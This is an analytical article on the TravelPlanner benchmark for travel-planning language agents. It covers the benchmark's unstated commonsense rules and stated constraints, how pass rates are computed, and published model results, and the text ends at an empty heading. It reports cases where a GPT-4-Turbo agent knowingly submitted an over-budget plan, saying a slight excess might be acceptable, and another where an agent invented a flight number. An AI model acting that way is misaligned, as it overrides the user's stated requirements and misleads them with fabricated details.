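# Unstated common-sense rules in travel-planning benchmarks for language agents

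## How a travel-planning benchmark scores stated and unstated requirements

A language agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a flight search. In *Language Agents*, Su, Yang and colleagues describe these agents as autonomous systems that follow instructions in ordinary language, in the real world or in a simulation. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In a travel-planning benchmark, each task is a traveller's request, such as three days in Tucson on a $1,400 budget, and the agent must respond with an itinerary.

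A travel request never contains everything the traveller wants. Someone who asks for a week in Colorado with her dog probably won't add that she wants to get home at the end, or that she would rather not see the same museum twice. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that scores an itinerary on both kinds of requirement, with one pass rate for those in the request and another for rules the request leaves out. The best model of early 2024 met every requirement, stated or unstated, in only 0.6% of its plans when it had to gather its own information.

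Travel differed from the usual planning tests, many of which came from puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks and the prompt states every permitted move. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (2024) contrasts the fixed rules of Blocksworld with TravelPlanner, where the agent has to work out from each new request what the user requires. Xie and colleagues had further reasons for choosing travel. A trip of several days involves many decisions that depend on each other, since the choice of city limits the choice of room and the price of the room limits what is left for meals. The agent also has to look up the information it needs. And most people can do the task, given the right tools and enough time. *ChinaTravel* (2026), a later benchmark, describes travel planning as combining real practical demand with a rigorous constraint-satisfaction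 problem. Other travel benchmarks differ in which requirements they state. Natural Plan, for example, states all its limits but not how it counts days.

### The task and its data

TravelPlanner contains 1,225 requests: 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Trips last three, five or seven days. For a three-day trip, the user names one city. For longer trips, the user names a state, and the agent must choose two cities in it for a five-day trip or three for a seven-day trip.

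The requests come in three levels of difficulty. An easy request is mostly for one person and sets only a budget. A medium request covers two to eight people and adds one requirement, which may concern room type, house rules or food. A hard request adds three requirements to the budget, and one of them can be a ban on flying or driving. In one hard request from the training set, a party of five in Indianapolis wants a week in three Colorado cities for $15,100. They are bringing pets, want entire rooms, and hope for Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

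The agent has six tools, which search for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They draw on the sandbox, a fixed database from which every item in a plan must come. It holds close to four million records, about 99% of them flights, along with 9,552 restaurants and 5,064 places to stay. Xie and colleagues deliberately made much of the data unreal to stop models from answering from memory. They took flight schedules from March 2022 but made up the fares by multiplying distance by a random factor. They also randomly assigned restaurants and Airbnb listings to cities, and house rules to listings. As a result, in the human-made plan for the Indianapolis party, the travellers stay in Grand Junction, Colorado, in a flat advertised as being on New York's Upper West Side. Similarly, a real restaurant in Denver counts as an error if the sandbox doesn't list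 it.

Programs check each plan against coded rules, because no request has a single correct answer to compare the plan with. Agents write their plans as ordinary text, so another language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the original experiments) first converts the text into a record with fixed fields for each day's city, transport, meals, attractions and lodging.

A perfect score is possible in principle, because every request has at least one plan that passes. Twenty graduate students wrote these plans, at about twelve minutes and 80 cents each, and Xie and colleagues accepted only plans that met every constraint in the evaluation script. They then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because the original budgets might have been too generous. The students' plans are not an ordinary human baseline, because the dataset excludes plans that failed the script.

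Agents can attempt the benchmark in two modes. In two-stage mode, the agent gathers information with the tools and then plans. It has at most 30 steps, and the planning stage can use only what the agent has saved in a notebook. In sole-planning mode, the model receives the destination cities, taken from the human-made plan, along with details of the flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions it needs, and only has to plan. Sole-planning mode gives clearer evidence about unstated rules, because a hotel missing from the plan can't be the result of a failed search.

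### The thirteen scored rules

TravelPlanner scores plans against eight commonsense constraints, which are rules the user's request does not state, and five kinds of hard constraint, which are requirements the request does state. "Hard" means binding and is unrelated to the benchmark's hard difficulty level. Even an easy request contains one hard constraint, the budget. Several of the failures in the table below come from plans that Xie and colleagues printed as case studies, and the rest are invented.

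| Kind | Constraint | What the plan must do | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within Sandbox | Use only items in the database | Books flight F1234567, which the model made up |
| Commonsense | Complete Information | Leave out nothing essential | Has no dinner or bed for a night in Tucson |
| Commonsense | Within Current City | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities | Puts lunch in Denver on a day spent in Alamosa |
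| Commonsense | Reasonable City Route | Move between cities sensibly and return to the start | Leaves a traveller from Oakland in Tucson |
| Commonsense | Diverse Restaurants | Use no restaurant twice | Has lunch on day one and breakfast on day two at the same café |
| Commonsense | Diverse Attractions | Visit no attraction twice | Goes to Denver Zoo on two different days |
| Commonsense | Non-conflicting Transportation | Combine means of transport sensibly | Drives the traveller's own car out and flies home |
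| Commonsense | Minimum Nights Stay | Stay as long as the listing requires | Books two nights in a flat with a three-night minimum |
| Hard | Budget | Cost no more than the stated sum | Costs 3,216 dollars against a limit of 3,000 |
| Hard | Room Rule | Choose lodging that permits what the party needs | Puts a six-year-old in a flat that bars children under ten |
| Hard | Room Type | Book the type of room requested | Books a private room for a group that wanted an entire flat |
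| Hard | Cuisine | Include every cuisine the user named | Offers American food only, when the user also asked for Mediterranean |
| Hard | Transportation | Avoid the means of travel the user ruled out | Books a flight for a group that refused to fly |

Some of the "commonsense" rules are less obvious than others. Almost anyone would agree that a traveller needs a bed for the night, but it is more doubtful that returning to a good café for a second lunch violates common sense. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of common sense differ and that their list rests on their own consensus.

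Some of the eight rules are closer to being stated than others. The user never mentions any of them, but the experimenters give the model a standing instruction to take all information from the supplied data and to make all details "align with commonsense". For ReAct and Reflexion, two of the planning strategies tested, the instruction also includes a requirement that meals and attraction visits be diverse, which nearly states two of the eight rules. However, the sample itinerary in that same instruction, the only example the model sees, breaks the restaurant rule by sending its travellers to the Olive Tree Cafe on both the second and third days.

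The model is meant to supply these rules itself. OSU NLP Group's *TravelPlanner Leaderboard*, run by the benchmark's developers at Ohio State University, forbids participants to write "direct hints of common sense" into their prompts, on the ground that such hints would help only with this benchmark. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024), however, gave its planning agents specific guidance on what it calls the evaluation's "odd rules". Commonsense pass rates from systems with and without such guidance don't measure the same thing.

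TravelPlanner also includes environment constraints, which it does not score separately. Xie and colleagues use the term for facts about the sandbox that limit the agent's options, such as no flight or road connecting two cities, or a city having no listed attractions. A good agent notices the empty search result and changes the route or the means of transport. A poor one usually either invents a flight, which fails the Within Sandbox check, or leaves the field blank, which fails the Complete Information check. Because those two checks already catch these errors, Xie and colleagues saw no need for a separate score. As a result, a failure on either check doesn't reveal its cause. The search may have returned nothing, or the model may have found suitable flights and copied the number wrongly.

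### Micro, macro and final pass rates

There are two ways to turn these checks into a percentage. The micro pass rate is the share of all individual constraint checks that are passed, pooled over all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that pass every check of one kind. Let $P$ be the set of plans and $C_p$ the set of constraints of one kind, commonsense or hard, that apply to plan $p$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

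$$\text{Micro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ passes } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

$$\text{Macro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ passes every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

Each formula yields two numbers, one for commonsense and one for hard constraints. The final pass rate puts both kinds together and counts only plans without any fault:

$$\text{Final pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ passes every commonsense and every hard constraint}]}{|P|}$$

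It can never be higher than the lower of the two macro rates, and it can be a good deal lower.

For commonsense constraints, the set $C_p$ always has eight members. For hard constraints, it has one member for an easy request, two for a medium one and four for a hard one. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which restates the scoring rules, notes that a check that does not apply counts as passed, so a plan cannot fail on cuisine if the traveller never mentioned food. The validation set has 60 requests at each level, which gives 1,440 commonsense checks and 420 hard-constraint checks.

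Two of the eight commonsense checks also determine whether a plan can earn any credit for the hard constraints, which are the requirements the user stated. The plan must be complete and use only sandbox items. OSU NLP Group explains on the project's website that if a plan names a hotel that isn't in the database, the program has no price to add to the total and no house rules to check. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a later planning system, labels such plans as unqualified for the hard checks. According to *HiMAP-Travel*, they automatically fail the hard constraints as a whole.

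An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Three parties each ask for a three-day trip to one city, with a budget and one other requirement, so eight commonsense checks and two hard checks apply to each plan.

- A couple going to Denver want Mexican food. Their plan is within budget and includes a Mexican dinner, but it sends them to the same café for two breakfasts.
- Three friends going to Houston want an entire flat. They get one at a price they can afford, but it has a three-night minimum and the plan books two nights.
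- A family going to Seattle are bringing a dog. Their plan obeys all eight commonsense rules and the flat accepts dogs, but the trip costs 60 dollars more than they allowed.

| Plan | Commonsense checks passed | Hard checks passed | Passes everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Houston | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Seattle | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | No |
| Micro pass rate | 22 of 24 (92%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | |
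| Macro pass rate | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | |
| Final pass rate | | | 0 of 3 (0%) |

The plans pass 27 of their 30 checks, but none of the plans is acceptable. Their micro pass rate is about 8 percentage points higher on commonsense constraints than on hard ones, while their macro pass rate is 33 points lower. Any claim about the gap between commonsense and hard pass rates therefore has to specify whether it uses the micro or the macro rate.

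Suppose the Houston plan also contains a restaurant that the model made up. This adds one commonsense failure, which lowers the commonsense micro rate from 92% to 88%. The scoring precondition also cancels both of the plan's hard passes, even though the flat and the budget have not changed, so the hard micro rate drops from 83% to 50%. The micro gap grows from 8 points to about 38.

### Three explanations for a gap

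If models pass one kind of check more often than the other, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may be right. For example, one may fit the rule on restaurants and another the rule on minimum stays.

Perhaps models fail to apply the rule against repeating restaurants because the request does not mention it, even if the same model would call the repetition silly when asked. Xie and colleagues set out to measure something close to this. They describe the commonsense pass rate as a test of whether an agent can bring common sense into a plan "without explicit instructions". If this explanation is right, stating the rule in the prompt should remove most of the failures on it. Hard constraints should be much less affected, because the request already contains them.

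Models may instead know each rule but fail to satisfy all of them together, because fixing one violation can cause another. For example, the cheapest flat may have a three-night minimum, but a third night there takes a night away from the next city, and the flight home then falls on another day and costs more. Xie and colleagues explain the low macro rates they found in a similar way, writing that agents satisfy some constraints while overlooking others. In one case they print, a traveller from Detroit had 3,000 dollars for three days in San Diego. The agent, based on GPT-4-Turbo, calculated that its plan cost 3,247 dollars and noted that this was over the limit. It swapped a lunch and a breakfast for cheaper ones, left the flights and the room unchanged, and submitted the plan at 3,216 dollars, remarking that a slight excess might be acceptable. The budget was a stated requirement and the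 agent took it into account throughout, so forgetting can't explain the failure. If this explanation is right, stating the unstated rules should help only a little, and failures should increase with the number of conflicting constraints, whether or not the user stated them.

The remaining possible explanation is that the difference comes from how the checks are built and counted. A model with no particular weakness, which had a 90% chance of passing each check independently of the others, would pass all eight commonsense checks in 43% of its plans. On the validation set's even mix of requests, it would pass all the hard checks in 79% of its plans, simply because there are fewer of them. The scoring precondition would lower that figure to about 64%, leaving the macro pass rate about 21 points higher for hard constraints than for commonsense ones. The micro pass rate would instead be higher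 for commonsense, at 90% against 73%, entirely because of the precondition. Real checks are not independent or equally difficult, so these figures don't estimate any actual model's performance. But if this explanation accounts for much of the difference, the gap should shrink or change sign when the same plans are counted differently. The content of the individual checks also matters, because a check that rejects sensible plans or accepts foolish ones changes the pass rate regardless of the model's ability.

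## What TravelPlanner's common-sense checks measure

TravelPlanner's eight commonsense checks require several different abilities, but a program with no common sense can pass most of them. As a baseline, Xie and colleagues tested a greedy search that contains no language model. It chooses the cheapest transport, room and restaurant, picks attractions at random, and on longer trips starts with the first cities in the search results. On the 1,000 test requests, it passed 72.0% of the commonsense checks (micro), or nearly six of the eight in an average plan. None of its plans passed all eight, probably because it sent the traveller to the same restaurant, the cheapest in town, for breakfast, lunch and dinner.

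A commonsense micro pass rate of about 70% is therefore weak evidence of common sense. The programmers presumably supplied some of the common sense when they decided which parts of a trip the program should fill in. Several of the checks also test other things, such as careful copying.

### Sorting the eight checks

A sensible person who read only the traveller's request and the finished itinerary could notice six of the eight kinds of violation, though they might not mind a repeated café. They would need the database to detect a stay shorter than the accommodation's minimum or a made-up flight number.

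| Constraint | What passing mainly requires | Could the friend spot a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable City Route | Knowledge of the world | Yes |
| Non-conflicting Transportation | Knowledge of the world | Yes, if she knows whose car it is |
| Within Current City | Knowledge of the world and consistent labelling | Yes |
| Diverse Restaurants | Social convention | Yes, but she may not object |
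| Diverse Attractions | Social convention | Yes, but she may not object |
| Complete Information | Completeness | Usually |
| Minimum Nights Stay | Reading a data field | No |
| Within Sandbox | Faithfulness to the data | No |

Reasonable City Route is the clearest test of common sense. A planner has to know that people travel between cities by some physical means and want to get home afterwards, and it wouldn't learn that from any database.

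Non-conflicting Transportation is more doubtful. Xie and colleagues give the example of a plan that conflicts because it includes both "self-driving" and "flight". A traveller who drove their own car and flew home would leave it at the destination, but many people fly to a state, hire a car and drive between two cities there. The rule is common sense only if "self-driving" always means driving the traveller's own car, and the prompt for the direct strategy, in which the model receives the data and writes a plan, doesn't establish that.

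Within Current City is hard to classify as a test of either common sense or correct labeling. The rule rests on knowledge of the world, since nobody can have lunch in Denver while spending the day in Alamosa. However, the sample itinerary puts a city name after every restaurant, attraction and room, and a model can get one of those labels wrong even when the plan is geographically possible. On a day that covers two cities, the plan must also list both as the current city, so a model that lists only one could presumably fail the check because of a dinner that the traveler could actually have.

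The two diversity rules rest on convention, since nothing prevents a second visit. Even the convention has exceptions for attractions. One Orlando itinerary, in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, data and code, lists a single theme-park ride as an attraction, and a family with a ten-year-old might well want to go on it twice. Diverse Restaurants also requires the model to keep track of many names, because a week's trip can include close to twenty meals. The rule makes it harder to stay within budget too, since each switch from the cheapest restaurant in a city makes the trip more expensive. A model may therefore repeat a restaurant because it overlooked the convention, lost track of the names, or was saving money, and the check gives the same result in each case.

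Minimum Nights Stay is the rule that least deserves to be called common sense, because general knowledge can't tell a planner that a particular flat requires three nights. The planner has to find the number in the listing, treat it as binding and count the consecutive nights in its own plan. In their error analysis, Xie and colleagues group this rule with the budget, a hard constraint, because both require the planner to think ahead about the whole trip. It also resembles the Room Rule, another hard constraint, because both require the planner to check a field in the listing. For the Room Rule, the planner compares that field with something the user mentioned, such as a dog, while for Minimum Nights Stay it uses the length of stay it has chosen itself.

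This rule is stricter than it looks because every trip length averages two nights per city. A three-day trip has two nights in one city, a five-day trip has four nights in two cities, and a seven-day trip has six nights in three. A flat with a three-night minimum can't be used on a three-day trip, and it fits a longer one only if another city gets a single night. A second Hugging Face dataset includes a three-day trip from Fort Lauderdale to Milwaukee that failed this rule. According to what appears to be the checker's output, reproduced on Hugging Face, the room that broke the rule was called "Affordable bedroom in the East Village!".

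To pass the Within Sandbox check, the planner only needs to copy accurately from the data. Xie and colleagues call a violation a hallucination, the usual term for something a model has made up. Most people would agree that a travel agent shouldn't invent flights, but a model can state this rule and still fail the check. In one of the published case studies, the agent had all the necessary information but miscopied a flight number, giving the outbound and return flights the same one.

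The Complete Information check depends on what counts as essential, and the checker seems fairly lenient here. The Orlando itinerary passes all eight checks even though it has no lunch on the last day. It also lists dinner in Orlando that day, but the flight home leaves at 17:54. An early dinner is possible, but the friend would at least ask about it. As Xie and colleagues describe them, the eight rules cover places, names and nights, but not the time of day.

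This sorting matters for the three explanations of the gap. If models fail because they don't apply unstated rules, their failures should be concentrated in the checks that depend on convention and world knowledge. Failures on Within Sandbox and Minimum Nights Stay fit that explanation poorly, but a commonsense pass rate combines them with failures on the other checks.

### How far the rules are unstated

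The users' requests leave the rules out. In one test request from the TravelPlanner dataset on Hugging Face, two people in Washington want to spend five days in two cities in North Carolina for $2,800. They want accommodation that allows parties, rooms they don't have to share, and no flights. They don't mention getting home, eating somewhere new each day, or the minimum stay.

But the model always receives the request inside a prompt. Besides the general instruction to follow common sense, the prompt contains information about the specific rules, more about some than others.

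- Every planning prompt that Xie and colleagues print states Within Sandbox outright.
- The prompts come close to stating Complete Information. They require flight numbers and the names of restaurants and accommodation, and they explain that a dash marks information the plan doesn't need.
- For Reasonable City Route, the hint is indirect. The prompts tell the model not to plan anything after the return to the departure city, which implies that there will be a return, and the sample itinerary is a round trip.
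- For Within Current City, the model learns how to record a day spent in two cities, and the sample shows where each city name goes.
- Diverse Restaurants and Diverse Attractions get a specific hint only in the prompts for ReAct and Reflexion, two strategies in which the model alternates between reasoning and action.
- Non-conflicting Transportation and Minimum Nights Stay get no specific hint in any of these prompts.

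Four of the eight rules are unstated in a strong sense under the direct prompt, but only two are under ReAct and Reflexion. A model that breaks the sandbox rule cannot have done so for lack of instruction. Of the two rules with no hint, one depends on an assumption about who owns the car and the other on a number in a listing. Neither is a good test of whether a model shares ordinary human expectations about a holiday.

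The sample itinerary includes two visits to the Olive Tree Cafe, and it also has almost nothing to do with the request printed above it. The request is for seven people to travel from Roanoke to Illinois for a week on a budget of $30,200. They want an entire room, some Italian and Chinese food, and no flights. The itinerary is a three-day round trip from Ithaca to Charlotte, with flights both ways.

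Xie and colleagues probably meant the sample to show only the layout. They instruct the model to follow the sample's format, and they describe all their experiments as zero-shot, which normally means that the model gets no worked example. A model might still treat the sample as a good answer and plan two meals at the same café, or include a flight when the user has ruled out flights. The ban on flights is a hard constraint, so the sample's mistakes could lower both the common-sense and the hard-constraint pass rates. The same flawed itinerary appears in the prompts for all four planning strategies in the original experiments, so comparing the strategies can't show how much it lowers the scores. Measuring that would require correcting the sample and running the same models again.

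### Unstated rules inside the stated requirements

Hard constraints have unstated parts too. The program that checks them, hosted on Hugging Face, calculates a plan's cost by fixed rules. It multiplies air fares and meals by the number of travellers, charges for one car per five people and one taxi per four, and counts attractions as free. For lodging, it divides the party size by the listing's maximum occupancy, rounds up, and multiplies by the nightly price.

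The user states only the total budget, and the direct prompt explains none of this arithmetic. Suppose seven people book a flat that sleeps four and costs 150 dollars a night. The program charges them 300 dollars a night because it assumes they need two such flats. A model that takes 150 dollars as the price for the whole group may go over budget. TravelPlanner records this as a failure on a stated requirement, although the model misunderstood an unstated convention. ReAct and Reflexion have an advantage because they can call a tool that works out the cost of a day's plan.

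The same formula also lets the seven people book a flat for two. The program calculates the cost of four flats, although the owner has only one to let. Neither the hard-constraint program nor any of the eight commonsense constraints treats this as an error. Most people would surely care more about everyone having a bed than about never eating at the same restaurant twice, which the commonsense constraints do check.

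The cuisine check appears to have a programming error. When a plan lists a breakfast in the departure city, the program skips that day's other meals. If a traveller has breakfast at home in Omaha and a Mexican dinner in Denver, the check doesn't count the dinner, and the plan fails if that was the trip's only Mexican meal. This lowers the hard pass rate, so the scoring flaws don't affect only the commonsense pass rate.

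### The scoring precondition

Two published accounts differ on how TravelPlanner scores a plan that is incomplete or uses items from outside the sandbox. OSU NLP Group says such plans are "excluded from the hard constraint pass rate calculation", whereas *HiMAP-Travel* says they automatically fail the hard constraints. The difference matters because, if these plans were excluded, the hard constraint pass rate would cover only plans that are complete and stay within the sandbox.

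Hugging Face's *TravelPlannerLeaderboard*, which holds the official scoring code, keeps the commonsense checks, the hard checks and the overall evaluation in separate files. The hard-constraint file doesn't contain the precondition, so the developers must apply it elsewhere. In that file, the program skips any hotel, restaurant or flight it can't find in the database and adds nothing to the bill. Without the precondition, a plan made up entirely of invented hotels, restaurants and flights would therefore cost zero dollars. It would meet any budget and satisfy any request about room type or house rules, and could fail only on a request for a particular cuisine or a ban on flying.

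The published scores show that the correct account is the one that keeps every request in the total. In two-stage mode, Gemini Pro delivered a plan for 28.9% of the 180 validation requests, which is 52 plans. Xie and colleagues give its hard macro pass rate as 0.6%. That matches one success among 180 requests, whereas one among 52 plans would be 1.9%, so requests without a plan stay in the total. Plans that fail the precondition stay in it too. All twelve nonzero hard macro pass rates that Xie and colleagues report for the validation set correspond to a whole number of plans out of 180. If disqualified plans dropped out, each model would have its own smaller total, and that pattern would be a remarkable coincidence. The micro rates support the same reading, since eleven of the twelve fit a whole number of checks out of 420, the full count for the validation set. The exception is the 60.8%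 for greedy search.

*HiMAP-Travel*'s description is therefore the accurate one. A disqualified plan can't add to the passes, but it still counts in the total.

### The objection to unreal data, and the case for fixed checks

Xie and colleagues gave each restaurant in the sandbox a random city and cuisine. The sample itinerary includes a restaurant in Charlotte called Bombay Vada Pav, named after an Indian snack, but the database may list it as Mexican or French. A person who guessed the cuisine from the name would often be wrong. An agent therefore does better on this test of common sense if it ignores what it knows about names and places and relies on the data field. Attractions are an exception, because their names and locations come from Google's records of real places.

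The description of the data also contains at least one mistake. Xie and colleagues write that they priced driving at 1 per unit of distance and a taxi at 0.15, which would make a taxi much cheaper than driving. In a travel record reproduced on Hugging Face, the taxi costs more. The 1,270 kilometres from Amarillo to Baton Rouge cost 63 by car and 1,270 by taxi. These prices are more sensible than the ones in the description, but anyone who rebuilt the sandbox from the paper would get different budgets.

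*TripTailor* (2025), a later benchmark, argues that TravelPlanner's simulated data make it hard to reflect actual travel conditions, and that evaluation in this field puts too much emphasis on specific constraints. *ChinaTravel* argues that existing benchmarks build their requests by filling slots from a fixed set of constraints, whereas real users combine requirements freely and often only imply them. If that is right, TravelPlanner's division into eight commonsense rules and five hard ones is too simple. A traveller who mentions that her mother uses a wheelchair has partly stated a requirement about hotels, which fits neither group.

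These objections are strong reasons not to use a TravelPlanner score to predict how well an agent would plan a real holiday. They matter less if the score is used to measure whether a model can follow a set of rules, because a model can obey a three-night minimum whether or not the flat is really in Milwaukee.

There is also a good case for fixed, automatic checks. Human judges could also handle requests that have many acceptable answers, but they would disagree about the second lunch at the café and would be expensive to recruit again for every new model. If the benchmark used live data, a plan that was affordable in March might not be in April. A closed database and a fixed set of programs give every agent the same information and the same rules. Anyone can also inspect the programs and find mistakes like the one in the cuisine check. The step that converts each plan into a record is less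 fixed because a language model does it, and a mistake by that model would look like an error in the plan.

Xie and colleagues don't claim that their eight commonsense rules are definitive, and they invite others to discuss and extend them. They also encourage developers to use the checker's feedback to train agents on the 45 training requests, which would be much harder to do with human judges.

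Fixed checks work best for comparing one model with another. If the rule against repeating a restaurant is too strict, it is too strict for every model, so their ranking may well stay the same. Comparing the commonsense pass rate with the hard pass rate is less reliable, because an overly strict commonsense rule lowers only the commonsense rate, unless it is one of the two rules a plan must pass before its hard constraints are scored.

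## TravelPlanner pass rates of models working without outside checks

Systems with outside help now solve nearly all of TravelPlanner's requests. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) reports a success rate of over 95% in sole-planning mode for a method called Mind Evolution. It also cites 97.0% on the test set for a system that uses a solver, a program that searches for a plan that meets formal constraints. Language models that plan on their own have done much worse, but their scores are more useful for studying unstated rules, because a program that reports violations also reveals the rules to the model.

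### The 2024 results

Xie and colleagues tested five language models, and GPT-4-Turbo performed best. All five are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table gives some of the results, in percent, on the 1,000 test requests. The sole-planning rows use the direct strategy.

| Planner | Mode | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
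|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Two-stage | 57.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Two-stage | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Sole-planning | 59.5 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Sole-planning | 67.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini Pro | Sole-planning | 64.7 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Sole-planning | 80.6 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
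| Greedy search | No language model | 72.0 | 0 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 0 |

In sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo's micro pass rate was 36 points higher on commonsense constraints than on hard ones, but its macro pass rate was 8 points lower. In two-stage mode, its micro rate was 53 points higher on commonsense constraints and its macro rate was 3.5 points lower. Whether the model appears better or worse at following the unstated commonsense rules than the hard constraints therefore depends on which rate is used.

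The number of checks is enough to explain the change of sign. Every plan faces eight commonsense checks but only one, two or four hard ones, or 2.29 on average across the test set's 348 easy, 333 medium and 319 hard requests. Xie and colleagues did not publish the estimates that follow, which only multiply their published rates. Suppose a plan has an 80.6% chance of passing each commonsense check and the results are independent. The expected commonsense macro pass rate is then

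$$0.806^8 \approx 0.178$$

With a 44.3% chance of passing each hard check, the expected hard macro pass rate is

$$0.348(0.443) + 0.333(0.443)^2 + 0.319(0.443)^4 \approx 0.232$$

The published figures are 15.2% and 23.1%. The second estimate is close partly by luck, since GPT-4-Turbo kept to the budget in 37.4% of its easy plans, not 44.3%. But the calculation shows that one model can do far better than another on individual commonsense checks and still have a lower commonsense macro rate.

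The gap between commonsense and hard-constraint pass rates doesn't change sign for every model. In sole-planning mode, Gemini Pro and Mixtral have higher commonsense rates than hard-constraint rates on both measures, because they passed so few hard checks that they usually failed at least one, even when the list was short.

Greedy search shows the same reversal as GPT-4-Turbo in an extreme form. Its hard macro pass rate of 31.8% was higher than that of any language model on the test set, but its commonsense macro pass rate was zero. Easy requests, where the budget is the only hard constraint, make up 34.8% of the test set, so a program that chooses only by price can meet all the stated requirements of many users, even though it repeats the cheapest restaurant at every meal. A change of sign between the micro and macro gaps is therefore not evidence of anything specific to language models.

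More elaborate prompting barely helped GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its final pass rate stayed between 0.4% and 0.7%, whether it reasoned step by step or used ReAct or Reflexion with a cost tool.

Xie and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo with Reflexion only on the 180 validation requests. Its hard macro pass rate was 40.0%, up from 22.2% with the direct strategy, but its commonsense macro pass rate fell from 17.2% to 6.1%. The fall is surprising because the Reflexion prompt includes an instruction to vary meals and attractions, and the direct prompt doesn't. The rate fell partly because the model delivered a plan for only 80.6% of requests, but even among the delivered plans, only about 8% passed every commonsense check. Perhaps the cost tool made the model prioritize saving money over the other rules. Xie and colleagues don't give the separate pass rates for this run that could test that idea.

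### Pass rates on each check

Pass rates differ widely between rules, which the overall rates don't show. The next table gives GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate on each check in the test set, in percent.

| Constraint | Sole-planning, easy | Sole-planning, medium | Sole-planning, hard | Two-stage, easy | Two-stage, medium | Two-stage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Attractions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
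| Reasonable City Route | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 54.9 |
| Complete Information | 94.5 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| Diverse Restaurants | 91.1 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Within Current City | 89.1 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Within Sandbox | 76.4 | 71.5 | 79.3 | 37.4 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Non-conflicting Transportation | 60.1 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 83.1 |
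| Minimum Nights Stay | 37.4 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 51.1 |
| Transportation | – | – | 77.5 | – | – | 18.6 |
| Cuisine | – | 57.5 | 46.7 | – | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Room Type | – | 45.7 | 56.7 | – | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Room Rule | – | 31.5 | 43.6 | – | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Budget | 37.4 | 35.1 | 25.1 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

In sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction in 1,000 plans, although neither the user nor the direct prompt had told it not to. Its plans brought the traveller home by a sensible route 99% of the time. Both rates should have been much lower if models generally applied common sense only when told to.

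The direct prompt gives no specific hint about four rules. Averaged over the test set, GPT-4-Turbo passed Diverse Attractions in 100% of plans, Diverse Restaurants in 90%, Non-conflicting Transportation in 68% and Minimum Nights Stay in 32%. It passed Within Sandbox, which the prompt states outright, in 76%. Whether the prompt mentions a rule is a poor predictor of whether the model will follow it. The two lowest rates are for unmentioned rules, and a reminder might well have helped with both, but neither rule tests only common sense.

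GPT-4-Turbo followed the unstated rule against mixing flights with driving, called Non-conflicting Transportation, much more often on hard requests (87.5%) than on easy or medium ones (less than 61%). This is probably because many hard requests explicitly forbid either flying or driving, which makes a plan that mixes the two less likely.

GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate on Reasonable City Route fell from 99% in sole-planning mode to 48% in two-stage mode. The model could evidently apply the rule that travellers must return home, but in two-stage mode it often stopped before gathering the information it needed. A complete plan for a seven-day trip needs information on four journeys, but the agent's notebook held an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving searches. In one case, the agent kept searching for flights in March 2023, although the sandbox covers only March 2022, and invented a flight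 after finding none.

GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate on Minimum Nights Stay, by contrast, rose from 32% in sole-planning mode to 48% in two-stage mode. Plans with a missing or invented flat probably often pass because the checker has no minimum stay to compare them with. This is more likely than GPT-4-Turbo becoming more careful about minimum stays when it had more to do. If so, some of the commonsense passes in two-stage mode result from other failures.

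### One rule and the macro pass rate

Multiplying the eight sole-planning rates within each difficulty level gives a more exact estimate of the commonsense macro pass rate than using their average. The products are 13.1% for easy requests, 8.1% for medium ones and 14.4% for hard ones, or about 12% overall. The estimate from the average rate was higher, at 18%, because the product for a given average is largest when all the rates are equal.

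The published rate, 15.2%, is a little above the 12% expected if the checks were independent, so passes seem to cluster slightly in the same plans. This isn't surprising, since a single-city trip gives the model fewer chances to break several rules at once.

Leaving out Minimum Nights Stay raises the estimate of GPT-4-Turbo's commonsense macro pass rate from 12% to about 37%, which would put it well above the hard macro pass rate of 23.1%. Which of the two rates is higher therefore probably depends on this one rule, which has more to do with reading a listing than with common sense. Leaving out Non-conflicting Transportation as well raises the estimate to about 54%.

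The gap between the commonsense and hard-constraint macro pass rates depends heavily on which rules the benchmark's designers put in each group. Removing rules can raise the hard-constraint rate too. Without the budget rule, for example, easy requests have no hard constraint left to fail. It would therefore be unfair to treat 37% or 54% as the "true" commonsense rate.

### How much the scoring precondition costs

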